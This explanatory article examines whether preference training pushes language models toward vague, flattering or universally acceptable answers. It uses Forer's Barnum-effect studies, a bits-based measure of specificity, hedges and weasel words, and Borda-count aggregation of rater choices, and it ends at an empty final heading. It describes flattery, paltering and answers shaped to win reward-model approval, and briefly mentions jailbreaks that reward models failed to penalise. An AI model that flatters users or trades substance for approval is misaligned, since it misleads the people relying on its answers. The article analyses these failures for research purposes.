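# Does training on human preferences favor vague answers that everyone can endorse?

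## How raters' choices train a model, and why vagueness might win

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece using probabilities learned from an enormous body of writing. After this initial training, it can continue almost any text, but it can't reliably answer a question or follow an instruction. Developers therefore add a stage called preference training, in which they show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and use the choices to adjust the model so that its answers win more comparisons. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

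Preference training teaches a model what people choose, which may differ from what helps them. Readers find little to object to in a vague answer, so a model that learns from their choices might drift toward answers that nearly everyone can accept but few can use. Psychologists have studied a similar pattern, called the Barnum effect, in which people reading horoscopes or bogus personality tests accept statements that fit almost anyone as accurate descriptions of themselves. Whether something similar happens with language models depends on how the training works and what people actually choose.

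### One prompt, two answers

The model draws its words at random from a set of probabilities, so it can give two different answers to the prompt "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" Suppose one begins "Regular exercise reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk" and goes on to explain how. The other reads "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair to illustrate vagueness. A reader could look up the claim about visceral fat, the fat around the internal organs, and it could turn out to be false. The second answer is so general that almost no discovery about exercise would contradict it, and changing one word would make it fit sleep or vegetables.

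A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Raters may be people paid by the developer or ordinary users who click on the answer they prefer. Each choice is recorded with the prompt and both answers, but not necessarily with the rater's reason. Many thousands of these records make up the preference data.

Nobody could ask a person about every answer a model might write, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It takes a prompt and a single answer and returns a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects these numbers to choices:

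P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Say the vague answer about exercise scores 1.5 and the specific one 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that raters would prefer the vague answer in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the preference data as probable as possible under the formula. Each time a rater picks a vague answer over a specific one, this adjustment raises the vague answer's score relative to the specific one's.

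The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a high score means that an answer would probably beat its rivals, which may all be poor. The single score also combines everything a rater might have cared about, including accuracy, tone and formatting. If vague answers in the data often won because they were also longer, a reward model could learn to reward vagueness. When raters disagree, one score represents all of them and ranks answers by their average win rate, a rule that voting theorists call the Borda count.

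In the last step, the language model writes new answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. Raters take no part in this step. If the reward model gives the vague answer about exercise a higher score, the updated language model will tend to give vague answers more often, perhaps also to questions about taxes or houseplants that no rater saw.

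Developers vary this method. Many add a penalty that reduces the reward as the model's probabilities move further from the starting model's, which limits how much the model can change to get a high score. Direct preference optimization uses no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly on the recorded pairs, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Developers can also replace human raters with an AI judge, a general language model instructed to compare or grade answers, in which case the judge's biases enter the training instead of the raters'.

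The training formula doesn't itself favor vagueness, since it would fit raters who love detail just as well. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that any such bias could arise because vague statements are harder to falsify, so raters may have penalized them less in the data from which reward models learn. A rater who catches one error in a specific answer has a reason to reject it, but would find no such error in an answer that says exercise "supports health." This is a conjecture about how people judge text, and a rater could just as easily reject the vague answer for being useless. Psychologists have been collecting evidence on part of this question since the 1940s.

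### Forer's classroom

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) criticized how his fellow clinical psychologists checked their personality tests. They would write an interpretation of a client's results, ask the client whether it was right, and count a yes as evidence for the test. Forer called this personal validation. He objected that everybody will agree with a statement that is true of everybody, so their agreement cannot show that the test has measured anything. A night-club graphologist had recently told him that handwriting analysis was scientific because clients confirmed the readings. Forer replied that a psychologist could get the same level of agreement blindfolded.

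Forer made the point with his introductory psychology class. After he described his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a questionnaire about hobbies, reading, secret hopes and the like, the students asked to take it, and 39 did. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with his or her name on it. The sketches were identical. Each had 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from a newsstand astrology book. He used a quiz scheduled for that day as an excuse to seat the students two places apart so that they couldn't compare sketches. The statements included "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you," "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" and "Security is one of your major goals in life." Another described the reader as outgoing at some times and reserved at others, which is true of almost everyone.

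The students rated the sketch from 0 to 5 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics. Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for a mean of 4.26. They rated the questionnaire slightly higher, at 4.31. They also marked each statement true, false or uncertain, accepting an average of 10.2 of the 13 as true. When Forer later read the first statement aloud and asked who had something similar, every student raised a hand and the class burst out laughing.

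The students were much more discriminating when they marked individual statements than when they rated the whole sketch. Thirty-eight of the 39 students accepted the statement about being self-critical, but only 12 accepted one that called some of their aspirations unrealistic. Only two students accepted all 13 statements, yet 16 gave the sketch full marks, so at least 14 gave it full marks despite doubting some part of it. Forer concluded that people go wrong more easily when they rate a description as a whole than when they judge it statement by statement. A rater who picks the better of two answers also makes an overall judgment, and the procedure doesn't require the rater to check each claim.

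*A New Way of Looking at the Barnum Effect and Its Links* (Poškus, 2014) examines the same weakness in a more controlled way. Poškus gave 243 university students a standard personality questionnaire and, some weeks later, one of four kinds of feedback: their real results, the reverse of their real results, a set of flattering statements, or statements describing an average person. The median accuracy rating was 6 out of 7 for the real results, the flattering statements and the average description, and 5 for the reversed results. Ratings of single statements were more informative. Among the students who received flattering feedback, these ratings tracked the questionnaire's measurements on four of the five traits. Poškus advises researchers to collect ratings of each statement as well as of the whole description.

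Forer's result has held up, though its size varies. *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (Gonthier and Thomassin, 2025) describes a similar exercise, run online as a class assignment. The 2,269 students who completed it gave their fake test an average of 3.59 on the 0-to-5 scale, according to The Ghana Report's *Why You Might Not Want to Trust a Personality Test*. That is lower than the 4.31 that Forer's students gave his questionnaire, but well above the middle of the scale.

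### What raises and lowers acceptance

By the mid-1980s psychologists had run dozens of variations. Dickson and Kelly (1985) reviewed them in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* and found two recurring influences. People accept a description more readily when the experimenter says it is specifically for them than when the experimenter presents the same text as generally true of people. They also accepted favorable descriptions more readily than unfavorable ones in nearly every study that varied the content. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, found the same effect of favorable content with fictitious predictions that participants believed an AI had made.

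Participants accepted a description about as readily from an inexperienced student as from a professional psychologist, and they accepted a computer printout no more readily than a handwritten description. The prestige of the source mattered mainly when the feedback was negative.

In some studies, training in psychology made people less accepting of generic personality sketches. Senior psychology majors rated a generic sketch less favorably than students in a class for non-majors did. In another experiment, first-year students found a generic sketch about as informative and useful as a real one, while clinical psychology students rated the real one higher on both. Expertise may also matter among the raters of language models, though judging a personality profile is a rather different skill from judging an answer about tax law.

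Dickson and Kelly also argue that people accept many Barnum statements because the statements fit and there is nothing else to compare them with, rather than simply out of gullibility. When asked directly, participants in two of the studies could say that a generic description was accurate but did not single them out. In one of the two, from 1984, participants judged a generic profile more accurate, but less individual, than their real results from an established personality inventory. A rater's choice could therefore depend on which of those two qualities comes to mind.

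### Two differences from preference training

Forer's students rated a single generic description, with no specific, well-founded sketch beside it to show them what it lacked. A rater of language models compares two answers, so if one says that exercise enhances well-being and the other explains what exercise does to visceral fat, the rater can see the difference. We can't infer from Forer's result which answer the rater would choose.

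The study that comes closest to comparing vague and specific text is about astrology. In *Belief in Astrology* (1991), French, Fowler and colleagues gave 52 people, mostly sixth-form college students, three horoscopes each: Forer's text with one sentence removed, a horoscope cast by a computer program from the reader's own date of birth, and somebody else's horoscope. On a scale of 1 to 5, Forer's text averaged 3.69, the reader's own horoscope 3.08 and the stranger's 3.06. The same people thus rated vague text above more specific text. But they rated each horoscope before going on to the next, so they never chose between them, and the more specific horoscopes could be accurate only by chance. The experiment therefore compares vague statements with specific ones that are often wrong, while preference data also contain many pairs in which the specific answer is right.

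The students also believed that the sketch was about them. Most answers from a language model are about something else, such as exercise or a piece of code, so readers cannot fill in missing details from their own lives as they can with a horoscope. Personal advice is a closer parallel. Someone who describes a quarrel with a sister and asks what to do will read the reply as meant for them, and in the studies Dickson and Kelly reviewed, people accepted a description more readily when they believed it was meant for them. A paid rater comparing two replies to a stranger's quarrel has no reason to read either reply that way. Any Barnum effect is therefore likely to be stronger in ordinary users' clicks than in paid raters' judgments, but the personality studies cannot confirm this.

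### Three links to test

Dickson and Kelly mention a possibility that closely resembles preference training, with a clinician in place of the language model. Clients praise vague, general interpretations, sometimes more than accurate, specific ones, and this praise may teach clinicians to write more of the vague ones. For that to happen, clients must prefer vague interpretations, clinicians must learn from the praise that vagueness earns it, and they must then change what they write. The hypothesis about language models has the same three steps, and each needs separate evidence.

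For training to favor vagueness, raters must choose the vaguer answer more often than the specific one when the two are otherwise alike. Ordinary preference data can hardly show whether they do, because vague answers tend to differ from specific ones in length and tone as well. Better evidence comes from counterfactual pairs, in which researchers rewrite one answer so that the two versions differ mainly in a single property.

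Reward models must then learn that choice from the data, or amplify it. They can also acquire biases that their raters do not share. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. On average, these features had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a moderate positive one with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36). These averages do not isolate the effect of vagueness, but they show that findings about raters cannot be assumed to hold for reward models, or vice versa.

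Finally, training on the reward must make the language model's answers vaguer. This might not happen even if the reward model is clearly biased toward vagueness. The language model has to produce some vague answers for the training to reinforce, the reward for vagueness must outweigh the reward for correct detail, and the penalty for straying from the starting model limits any change. The direct test is to compare a model's answers to the same prompts before and after preference training. If the answers do become vaguer, raters are only one possible cause, because a flaw in the reward model or the biases of an AI judge could have the same effect.

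## Vague, hedged, flattering and neutral answers told apart

An answer can seem noncommittal because it is vague, hedged, flattering or neutral. These properties often occur together, but each can occur alone, and a rater who dislikes one may not mind another.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job for a startup. The startup has offered them $80,000 a year and 0.5% of its shares, and it has enough cash for nine months. They earn $95,000 at an insurance company and have four months of savings. Here are six possible answers:

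- Specific and confident: "Stay. The startup will fail to raise more money before its cash runs out."
- Specific with a probability: "Stay. There's about a 70% chance that the startup will fail to raise more money before its cash runs out."
- Vague and confident: "This is an important decision. Be true to your values and think about the long term."
- Vague and hedged: "Some experts suggest that startups could be risky, though they may be rewarding for some people."
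- Flattering: "You clearly have the talent and courage to thrive at a startup. Take the job!"
- Neutral but detailed: "The move would cut your pay by $15,000 a year. If the company sold for $50 million and you still held 0.5%, you'd get $250,000 before tax. If it closed, your savings would last four months."

### Specificity in bits

A claim is specific if it is true of few cases and vague if it is true of most. To put a number on this, take p, the share of cases in which the claim is true:

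specificity = −log₂(p)

A claim's information content can be measured in bits. A claim true of half of all cases carries 1 bit, one true of a quarter carries 2, and each further halving adds another. A statement true of 95% of people therefore carries 0.07 bits, while one true of 5% carries 4.3, almost 60 times as much. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed this measure in 1952, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005). If Forer's students judged themselves correctly, the statement about being self-critical carried 0.04 bits and the one about unrealistic aspirations carried 1.7.

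Using the measure requires counting cases. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, counted them for statements about people, using the public database Wikidata. Of the 12,352,844 people in it, 135,340 were born in England and 20,313 in London. By these counts, "Alan Turing was born in England" carries 6.5 bits, "Alan Turing was born in London" carries 9.2, and "Alan Turing is a person" carries none. Goren and colleagues convert the counts to a score between 0 and 1 instead of bits, which gives 0.28 for England and 0.39 for London.

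The number also depends on the comparison group. Among people born in England, a London birthplace carries only 2.7 bits. For the job question, the natural group is other people who ask whether to join a startup. An answer is specific if its prediction would come true, or its recommendation would be right, for few of them. "Think about the long term" suits nearly everyone who asks, so it carries almost no information. If staying is right for half of them, "Stay" carries 1 bit, which is less than its bluntness might suggest. Nobody has such counts for most answers, so the measure is more useful for ranking claims than for scoring them exactly.

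Philosophers usually call a word "vague" when it has borderline cases. "Short" is vague in this sense because no research could find the exact height at which a man stops being short. People who complain about vague advice are using another sense of the word, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes as "synonymous with abnormal generality."

### Truth, length and breadth

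A specific claim rules out more possibilities, so it can be wrong in more ways, but it may still be right. The encyclopedia's article on information gives the example of a caterer preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "There will be 201 people" is false but more informative than the true claim "There will be between 100 and 200 people." If every number from 1 to 400 were equally likely beforehand, the false claim would carry 8.6 bits of information and the true one 2.0. "The startup will survive or it won't" carries 0 bits, because it cannot be false. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted that a contradiction, which they called "too informative to be true," gets an infinite score.

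A claim can also be specific without being falsifiable. For example, "If you'd joined a startup in 2019, you'd be a manager by now" rules out many other outcomes, but nobody can check it.

Length is a poor guide to how much information a text contains. Programs that check long texts for accuracy often split them into separate claims and report the share that a reliable source supports. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden that states ten times that he is human would get a perfect score. They propose removing repetition and weighting each remaining claim by how surprising it would be to someone who already knew what was true of every subject, such as that the person exists and breathes. Ten different truisms would score only slightly higher than one repeated ten times. If each is true of 95% of people, independently of the others, together they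 carry 0.7 bits of information, far less than a single claim true of 5%.

Breadth is the number of points an answer covers, and depth is how much detail it gives about each. Bharadwaj and colleagues combine the two by defining vagueness as making many non-specific claims instead of a few specific ones. This makes sense when answers are equally long, since covering more points leaves fewer words for each. But if a reward model scores their vague versions higher, the cause might be the number of points covered rather than the lack of detail. An answer can be broad and specific, like the neutral one about the startup, which covers pay, shares and savings with a figure for each. It can also be narrow and vague, like "Startups are risky," which makes one point and gives very little detail.

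### Hedges and weasel words

Someone who isn't sure of a precise claim can say it with less confidence or say something less precise. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) distinguish the two in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*. In one of their examples, a model asked when Brexit happened most often answers 2020 but sometimes answers 2019. It could say "probably 2020," which is a hedge, or "in 2019 or 2020," which is vaguer but needs no hedge. They treat a claim as ruling out some of the ways the world might be. A less precise claim leaves more possibilities open, and a refusal to answer leaves all of them open.

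A hedge can itself be informative. Suppose that one in five startups in this position fails to raise more money, and that the user knows this. Learning for certain that this one will fail would give the user −log₂(0.2) = 2.3 bits. Learning that the chance is 70% gives less, but still something. If the 70% is accurate, the average gain is

0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.8) ≈ 0.8 bits.

If the user had already put the chance at 70%, the gain would be zero. The confident answer would seem to give the user the full 2.3 bits, but if the true chance is 70%, it has a 30% chance of being wrong.

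One startup's success can't refute a 70% forecast, but a long run of such forecasts can be shown to be wrong if far more or fewer than 70 of every 100 come true. Even a number can be ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues point out that "I think there is an 80% chance" may describe how sure the model is without indicating how often such answers are correct. Phrases like "likely" and "I guess" are even harder to interpret because they don't specify a level of confidence.

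Weasel words give the reader even less information. "Some experts suggest that startups could be risky" names no experts and no probability, and it would remain true if nearly all experts disagreed. The same words fit almost any debated claim. A hedge, unlike weasel words, indicates how confident the reader should be. "Probably", for example, means at least that the speaker thinks the claim is more likely true than false.

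### Flattery and neutrality

Flattery is praise or agreement that the user's claim or work does not warrant. It can be vague, as in "Great question!", or specific, as in "Your business plan is the best I've read this year." The flattering answer about the startup recommends taking the job, so it is more specific than the advice to think about the long term. It is flattery because the user has given no evidence of talent or courage. A reader needs to know something about the user or the work to recognize flattery, because the same sentence could be fair praise for someone else.

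A neutral answer doesn't choose between positions, but it can give the user figures that could change their decision. "There are good arguments on both sides" is equally neutral but gives the user no information that would help them decide.

A universally endorsable answer is one that few raters would reject, whatever their views or situation. It can be specific and take a clear position rather than stay neutral. For example, almost every rater would accept that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The number of bits in a claim depends on how many cases it is true of, not on how many raters accept it. Vagueness is easy to confuse with universal endorsement because a Barnum statement carries few bits and is accepted by most raters.

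The six answers compare as follows:

| Answer | Specificity | Stated confidence | Flattery | Recommendation | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and confident | High | Full | No | Stay | The startup raises money in time |
| Specific with a probability | High | 70% | No | Stay | Over many such forecasts, far more or fewer than 70% come true |
| Vague and confident | Almost none | Full | No | None | Almost nothing |
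| Vague and hedged | Almost none | Unclear | No | None | Almost nothing |
| Flattering | Some | Full | Yes | Leave | The user struggles at the startup |
| Neutral but detailed | High | Full | No | None | A mistake in the figures |

The two answers that predict a failure to raise money differ only in stated confidence, so a rater who prefers the confident one is penalizing the hedge, which doesn't show a preference for vagueness. A rater who prefers the advice about values to the neutral figures is choosing the vaguer of two answers that both leave the decision to the user.

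### Hard cases

An answer that begins with "It depends" can be precise. Suppose the chatbot replies, "It depends on whether investors have signed a new funding agreement. If they have, go. If they haven't, stay." This rule gives different advice to people in different situations, and it settles the decision once the user finds out about the agreement. A program that searches for phrases such as "it depends" would treat this reply the same as "It depends on your circumstances," which gives everyone the same non-answer.

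A vague answer is a fault only when a more specific one could be justified, and for some questions none can. If the user asks whether the startup will still exist in ten years, nobody knows, and an honest reply can offer little more than the survival rate of similar companies. If the user asks how many months of savings make it safe to quit, the word "safe" has borderline cases. "Seven and a half months" would be more specific than "at least six," but no evidence could show that the extra precision was right.

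An answer can also fail in the opposite way, by making a precise claim without support. In a February 2023 demonstration, Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The claim was off by nearly two decades, and Google's parent company lost roughly $100 billion in market value after the launch. Goren and colleagues, who recount the episode, note that Bard could have left out "very first" and still been informative. The false claim scored higher on the bits measure than the true one that could have replaced it, so specificity alone can't be the goal.

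Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, call a claim overcommitted if the evidence doesn't support it at the level of detail stated. In their example, a draft answer gives the place and year an agreement was signed, but the evidence supports only the place, Geneva. The writer could refuse to answer, delete the sentence, or keep Geneva and drop the year. The last option gives the reader everything the evidence supports. Dropping the year makes the answer vaguer, but the answer still states the place just as firmly. Someone who compared the two versions without seeing the evidence could easily mistake this correction for evasiveness.

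Finally, the best advice may be a truism. "Don't resign until you have the offer in writing" is right for practically everyone who changes jobs, so it carries almost no bits, yet it could save this user from a disaster. Bits measure how much a claim distinguishes this user from others. They don't measure what the user has forgotten or how much is at stake. Bar-Hillel and Carnap similarly gave logical truths zero semantic information but accepted that such a truth might still be informative to a particular person in a psychological sense. A single generic sentence is therefore weak evidence that an answer is bad. Giving every user the same sentence and adding nothing about the nine months of cash is more worrying.

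### Bullshit and its four forms

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt complained in *On Bullshit* that everyone recognizes bullshit but nobody has a theory of it. His own theory, first published in 1986, concerns the speaker's attitude. Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, quotes him as saying that the essence of bullshit is "indifference to how things really are." A bullshitter doesn't need to believe that he knows the truth, as a liar must in order to try to hide it. A reviewer in the magazine Philosophy Now points out that bullshit may therefore happen to be correct.

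On this definition, vagueness and bullshit are separate. An adviser who admits having no idea whether a startup will last is vague but cares about the truth. One who invents a 70% chance to sound like an expert is bullshitting, even if 70% turns out to be right.

It is hard to know whether a language model has any attitude to truth. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose 2002 reply to Frankfurt a writer in Prospect describes, argued for defining bullshit by the product instead of the process behind it. A definition of that kind is easier to apply to a chatbot. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, keep Frankfurt's idea of indifference but also sort the text itself into four forms, which they later count in models before and after preference training:

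- Empty rhetoric is fluent, persuasive language without substance, such as "This red car combines style, charm, and adventure that captivates everyone."
- Weasel words are ambiguous qualifiers and unnamed authorities that avoid a firm statement, as in "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases."
- Paltering is the use of true statements to mislead. A salesperson might mention an investment fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risks.
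- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence, for example that a delivery system saves significant time when nobody has measured it.

Only empty rhetoric and weasel words are necessarily vague. Paltering can include many accurate details. For example, a recruiter could say that the shares might bring $250,000 and omit that the company has nine months of cash. An unverified claim can also be precise, such as an invented statistic. By this classification, a model could therefore produce more bullshit while its answers became more specific.

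Weasel words are also harder to tell from honest hedges in practice than in principle. Liang and colleagues use an AI judge to label answers, and its instructions list "some," "many," "might" and "could" as typical weasel words. "The startup might fail, and I'd put the chance at 70%" contains "might," although it states a degree of confidence. People also disagree about which answers contain weasel words. When ten participants independently judged each of 30 answers, their agreement on weasel words was 0.03, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and it was no higher than 0.18 for any of the other forms.

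## Why approval can favor claims that rule little out

A specific claim can lose a rater's approval because the rater notices it is false, or because it is true but useless to that rater. Vague claims largely avoid both problems. Whether vague claims get more approval overall depends on how closely raters check and how much raters differ from one another.

### One rater who might notice a mistake

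Consider one rater judging one claim. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the claim earns approval g for being interesting and has probability p of being true. If it is false, the rater notices with probability d and deducts c. On average, the claim earns

approval = g − (1 − p)dc

Suppose c is 5. A specific claim about how much exercise lowers the risk of diabetes scores 1 for interest and has a 70% chance of being true. "Exercise supports health" scores 0.3 for interest but has a 98% chance.

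| Chance that the rater notices a mistake (d) | Specific claim | Vague claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | −0.13 | 0.23 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.20 |

The specific claim wins only while d is below 0.5. Oddly, a developer who hired better fact-checkers would end up rewarding vaguer answers, because noticing mistakes can only lower approval in this model, and the specific claim is 15 times as likely to be wrong.

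Real raters may also give a claim credit when they look it up and find that it is true. Suppose a rater has the same chance d of confirming a true specific claim as of catching a false one, and adds v for a confirmed claim but nothing for the vague claim, because nobody doubted it. The specific claim then earns g + pdv − (1 − p)dc. If v is more than 1, which is a fifth of the penalty for a mistake, the specific claim gets more approval than the vague one no matter how good the rater is at catching errors. If v is more than about 2.1, better checking raises the specific claim's approval.

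Greater accuracy also favors specific claims. Even without credit for true details, a specific claim with more than an 84% chance of being true beats the vague one with a rater who catches every mistake. The pull toward vagueness should therefore be weakest on questions the model can answer reliably. If raters reject an answer over a single error, the pull should be stronger for answers that make many claims, because five independent claims that are each 90% likely to be true have only a 59% chance of all being true.

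A rater may be right to prefer the vague claim. Suppose a specific claim about diabetes would do the user five times as much harm if false as it would do good if true. A 70% chance of being true is then too low to justify making the claim. Approval is misleading when a rater penalizes an error out of proportion to its harm, for example by rejecting a useful page of advice over a wrong date.

Raters who rarely notice mistakes create the opposite problem. When d is 0, approval depends only on how interesting a claim is, so an invented statistic gets as much approval as a real one. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that users sometimes picked the answer with more errors, although truthfulness was the value they requested most. This hints that d is well below 1, but it doesn't tell us what d is, because users may have noticed the errors and cared more about something else.

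### Many raters who want different things

Vague answers can also win when every answer is true and no rater makes a mistake. Suppose three equal groups of raters judge answers to the prompt "How should I get fit?" One group has bad knees, one has only ten minutes a day, and one wants to run a marathon. The language model produces a swimming plan, a set of short workouts, a running plan, and a generic answer, "Find an activity you enjoy, start slowly and be consistent." Each group ranks its own plan first, the generic answer second, and the other two plans tied for last.

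The reward model sees the prompt and the answers, but not the raters' knees. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice without being an input to the reward model. They prove that the usual way of fitting scores, with the Bradley–Terry formula, combines the choices of such raters by Borda count, or average win rate:

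B(a) = average of P(a beats b) over the other answers b

The theorem is that r(a) > r(b) exactly when B(a) > B(b). It assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. A tie counts as half a win for each answer.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the scores that best fit the data rank answers in the same order as their average win rates. With those scores, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, since otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the two rankings match. The underlying equation goes back to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

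In the fitness example, two of the three groups prefer the generic answer to any one plan, so it wins two-thirds of those comparisons. When two plans are compared with each other, each plan's own group prefers it and the undecided third group splits evenly, so the plans tie.

| Answer | Against swimming | Against short workouts | Against running | Against generic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
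| Swimming | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Short workouts | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Running | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Generic | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | – | 0.67 |

The generic answer gets the highest score, though nobody ranks it first. (Siththaranjan and colleagues' own formula also counts each answer's tie with itself, which changes the averages slightly but not their order.)

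Even with this modest lead, training can make the model give the generic answer almost every time. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the table put the generic answer 0.69 above each plan. In the standard theory of RLHF, as Halpern and colleagues explain, training multiplies an answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. β is larger when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weaker. If the model initially gave all four answers equally often, after training it would give the generic one 40% of the time with β = 1 and 91% with β = 5.

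Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favoring broad acceptability over strong support. They also relay a long-standing criticism from voting theory that Borda count can favor bland options over distinctive ones that some voters love and others hate.

### When the largest group wins

A broadly acceptable answer can lose to the one that the largest group prefers. Suppose 60% of raters have bad knees and want a swimming plan, while the other 40% hope to run a marathon and want a running plan. Each group ranks its own plan first, a generic answer second and the other group's plan last. Swimming wins 60% of its comparisons with either rival, for an average of 0.6. The generic answer wins 40% against swimming and 60% against running, for an average of 0.5, and running averages 0.4.

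Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on averaged preferences produces "preference mediocrity," meaning answers that partly satisfy everyone but fully satisfy no one. But in her example, where 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer nuanced caveats, the trained model becomes direct, which fully satisfies the majority at the minority's expense. Averaging produces mediocrity only if a compromise answer is available and the groups are divided in a way that favors it.

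With three groups and the four fitness answers, the generic answer wins as long as no group has 60% of the raters, so it can win even when most raters rank another plan first. Suppose 55% have ten minutes a day, 25% have bad knees and 20% want to run a marathon. The short workouts beat every other answer head-to-head, including the generic one by 55% to 45%. But they average 0.63 across these comparisons, while the generic answer averages 0.67 because it easily beats swimming and running. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count that preference training inherits. The more groups there are, the larger the majority the generic answer can overcome. With ten groups and a plan for each, it wins unless one group has more than 83% of the raters.

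The outcome also depends on which answers are compared. Suppose the language model produces three paraphrases of the short workouts, and raters are indifferent between the copies. The generic answer is now compared with its strongest competitor four times, and the short workouts win by 0.563 to 0.558, although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates are common in text from language models, which tend to give the same few answers in many wordings. One proposed correction gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others.

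Borda count results from how developers collect and fit the data, and they could do either differently. Many have several raters judge each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, a rule called Copeland's, which picks the short workouts in the 55% example. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a proof that the scores also follow majority preferences when only one rater labels each pair. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs training formulas that correspond to other voting rules. None of this would help in the original example with three equal groups, because the generic answer beats every plan by two to one, so it also wins under majority rule.

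Real reward models also don't meet the theorem's assumptions. They score all answers to all prompts with the same parameters, so changing one answer's score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can make a reward model rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers it. Dong and colleagues show that a reward model that represents answers too coarsely can't give different scores to answers that raters distinguish. For example, it couldn't score a good swimming plan above a bad one if it represented both the same way. The group examples therefore show what averaging can do, but not how often it does so in practice.

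### How much each rater cares

A generic answer that wins by Borda count may still be the best single answer for a mixed audience. In the example with three equal groups, suppose a rater's own plan is worth 1 to them, the generic answer is worth u, and another group's plan is worth 0. Each plan is then worth an average of 1/3 across all raters, so the generic answer is better if u is above 1/3 and much worse if u is 0.1. Raters would make the same choices in both cases, because a comparison records which answer someone preferred but not by how much.

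Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US federal grant for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users then have slightly less to read, but low-income students miss information they may need to afford college. Here, preference training removes a specific, checkable detail because it is useful to only a few people.

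Ratings that vary with the strength of a preference don't solve this, because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as preferences get stronger. Someone who prefers a tailored answer to a generic one by 1 point picks it 73% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 5 points picks it 99% of the time, so a preference five times as strong adds only about a third more votes. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) proves that, in a simplified statistical model, standard reward fitting discounts the preferences of people who strongly favor one answer. This discounting can also be a safeguard, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

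The problem disappears if raters want the same things and differ only through random error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned scores then rank answers by their average value to raters, provided the error is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, and a mild further condition holds. The generic answer to the fitness question benefits because raters disagree about it much less than they do about the plans.

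Their method for detecting such disagreement, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean and a variance for each answer. These are used to calculate r², the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. The rest comes from disagreement over the same answer. They tested the method on a public dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. When they trained on each half separately, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness. When they combined the halves without labeling which pairs came from which half, r² fell to 0.53, so the method had detected the hidden difference.

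They also propose ranking answers by the low end of their predicted range of scores. In a test on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25% of cases. The best cautious version did so in 13% and was nearly as good at judging helpfulness. On the fitness question, however, this method would favor the generic answer, because someone who wanted to run a marathon would give the swimming plan a low score, while nobody would give the generic answer a very low one. The predicted range is more useful here as a warning that the prompt leaves out something important about the user.

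### Telling the rater who is asking

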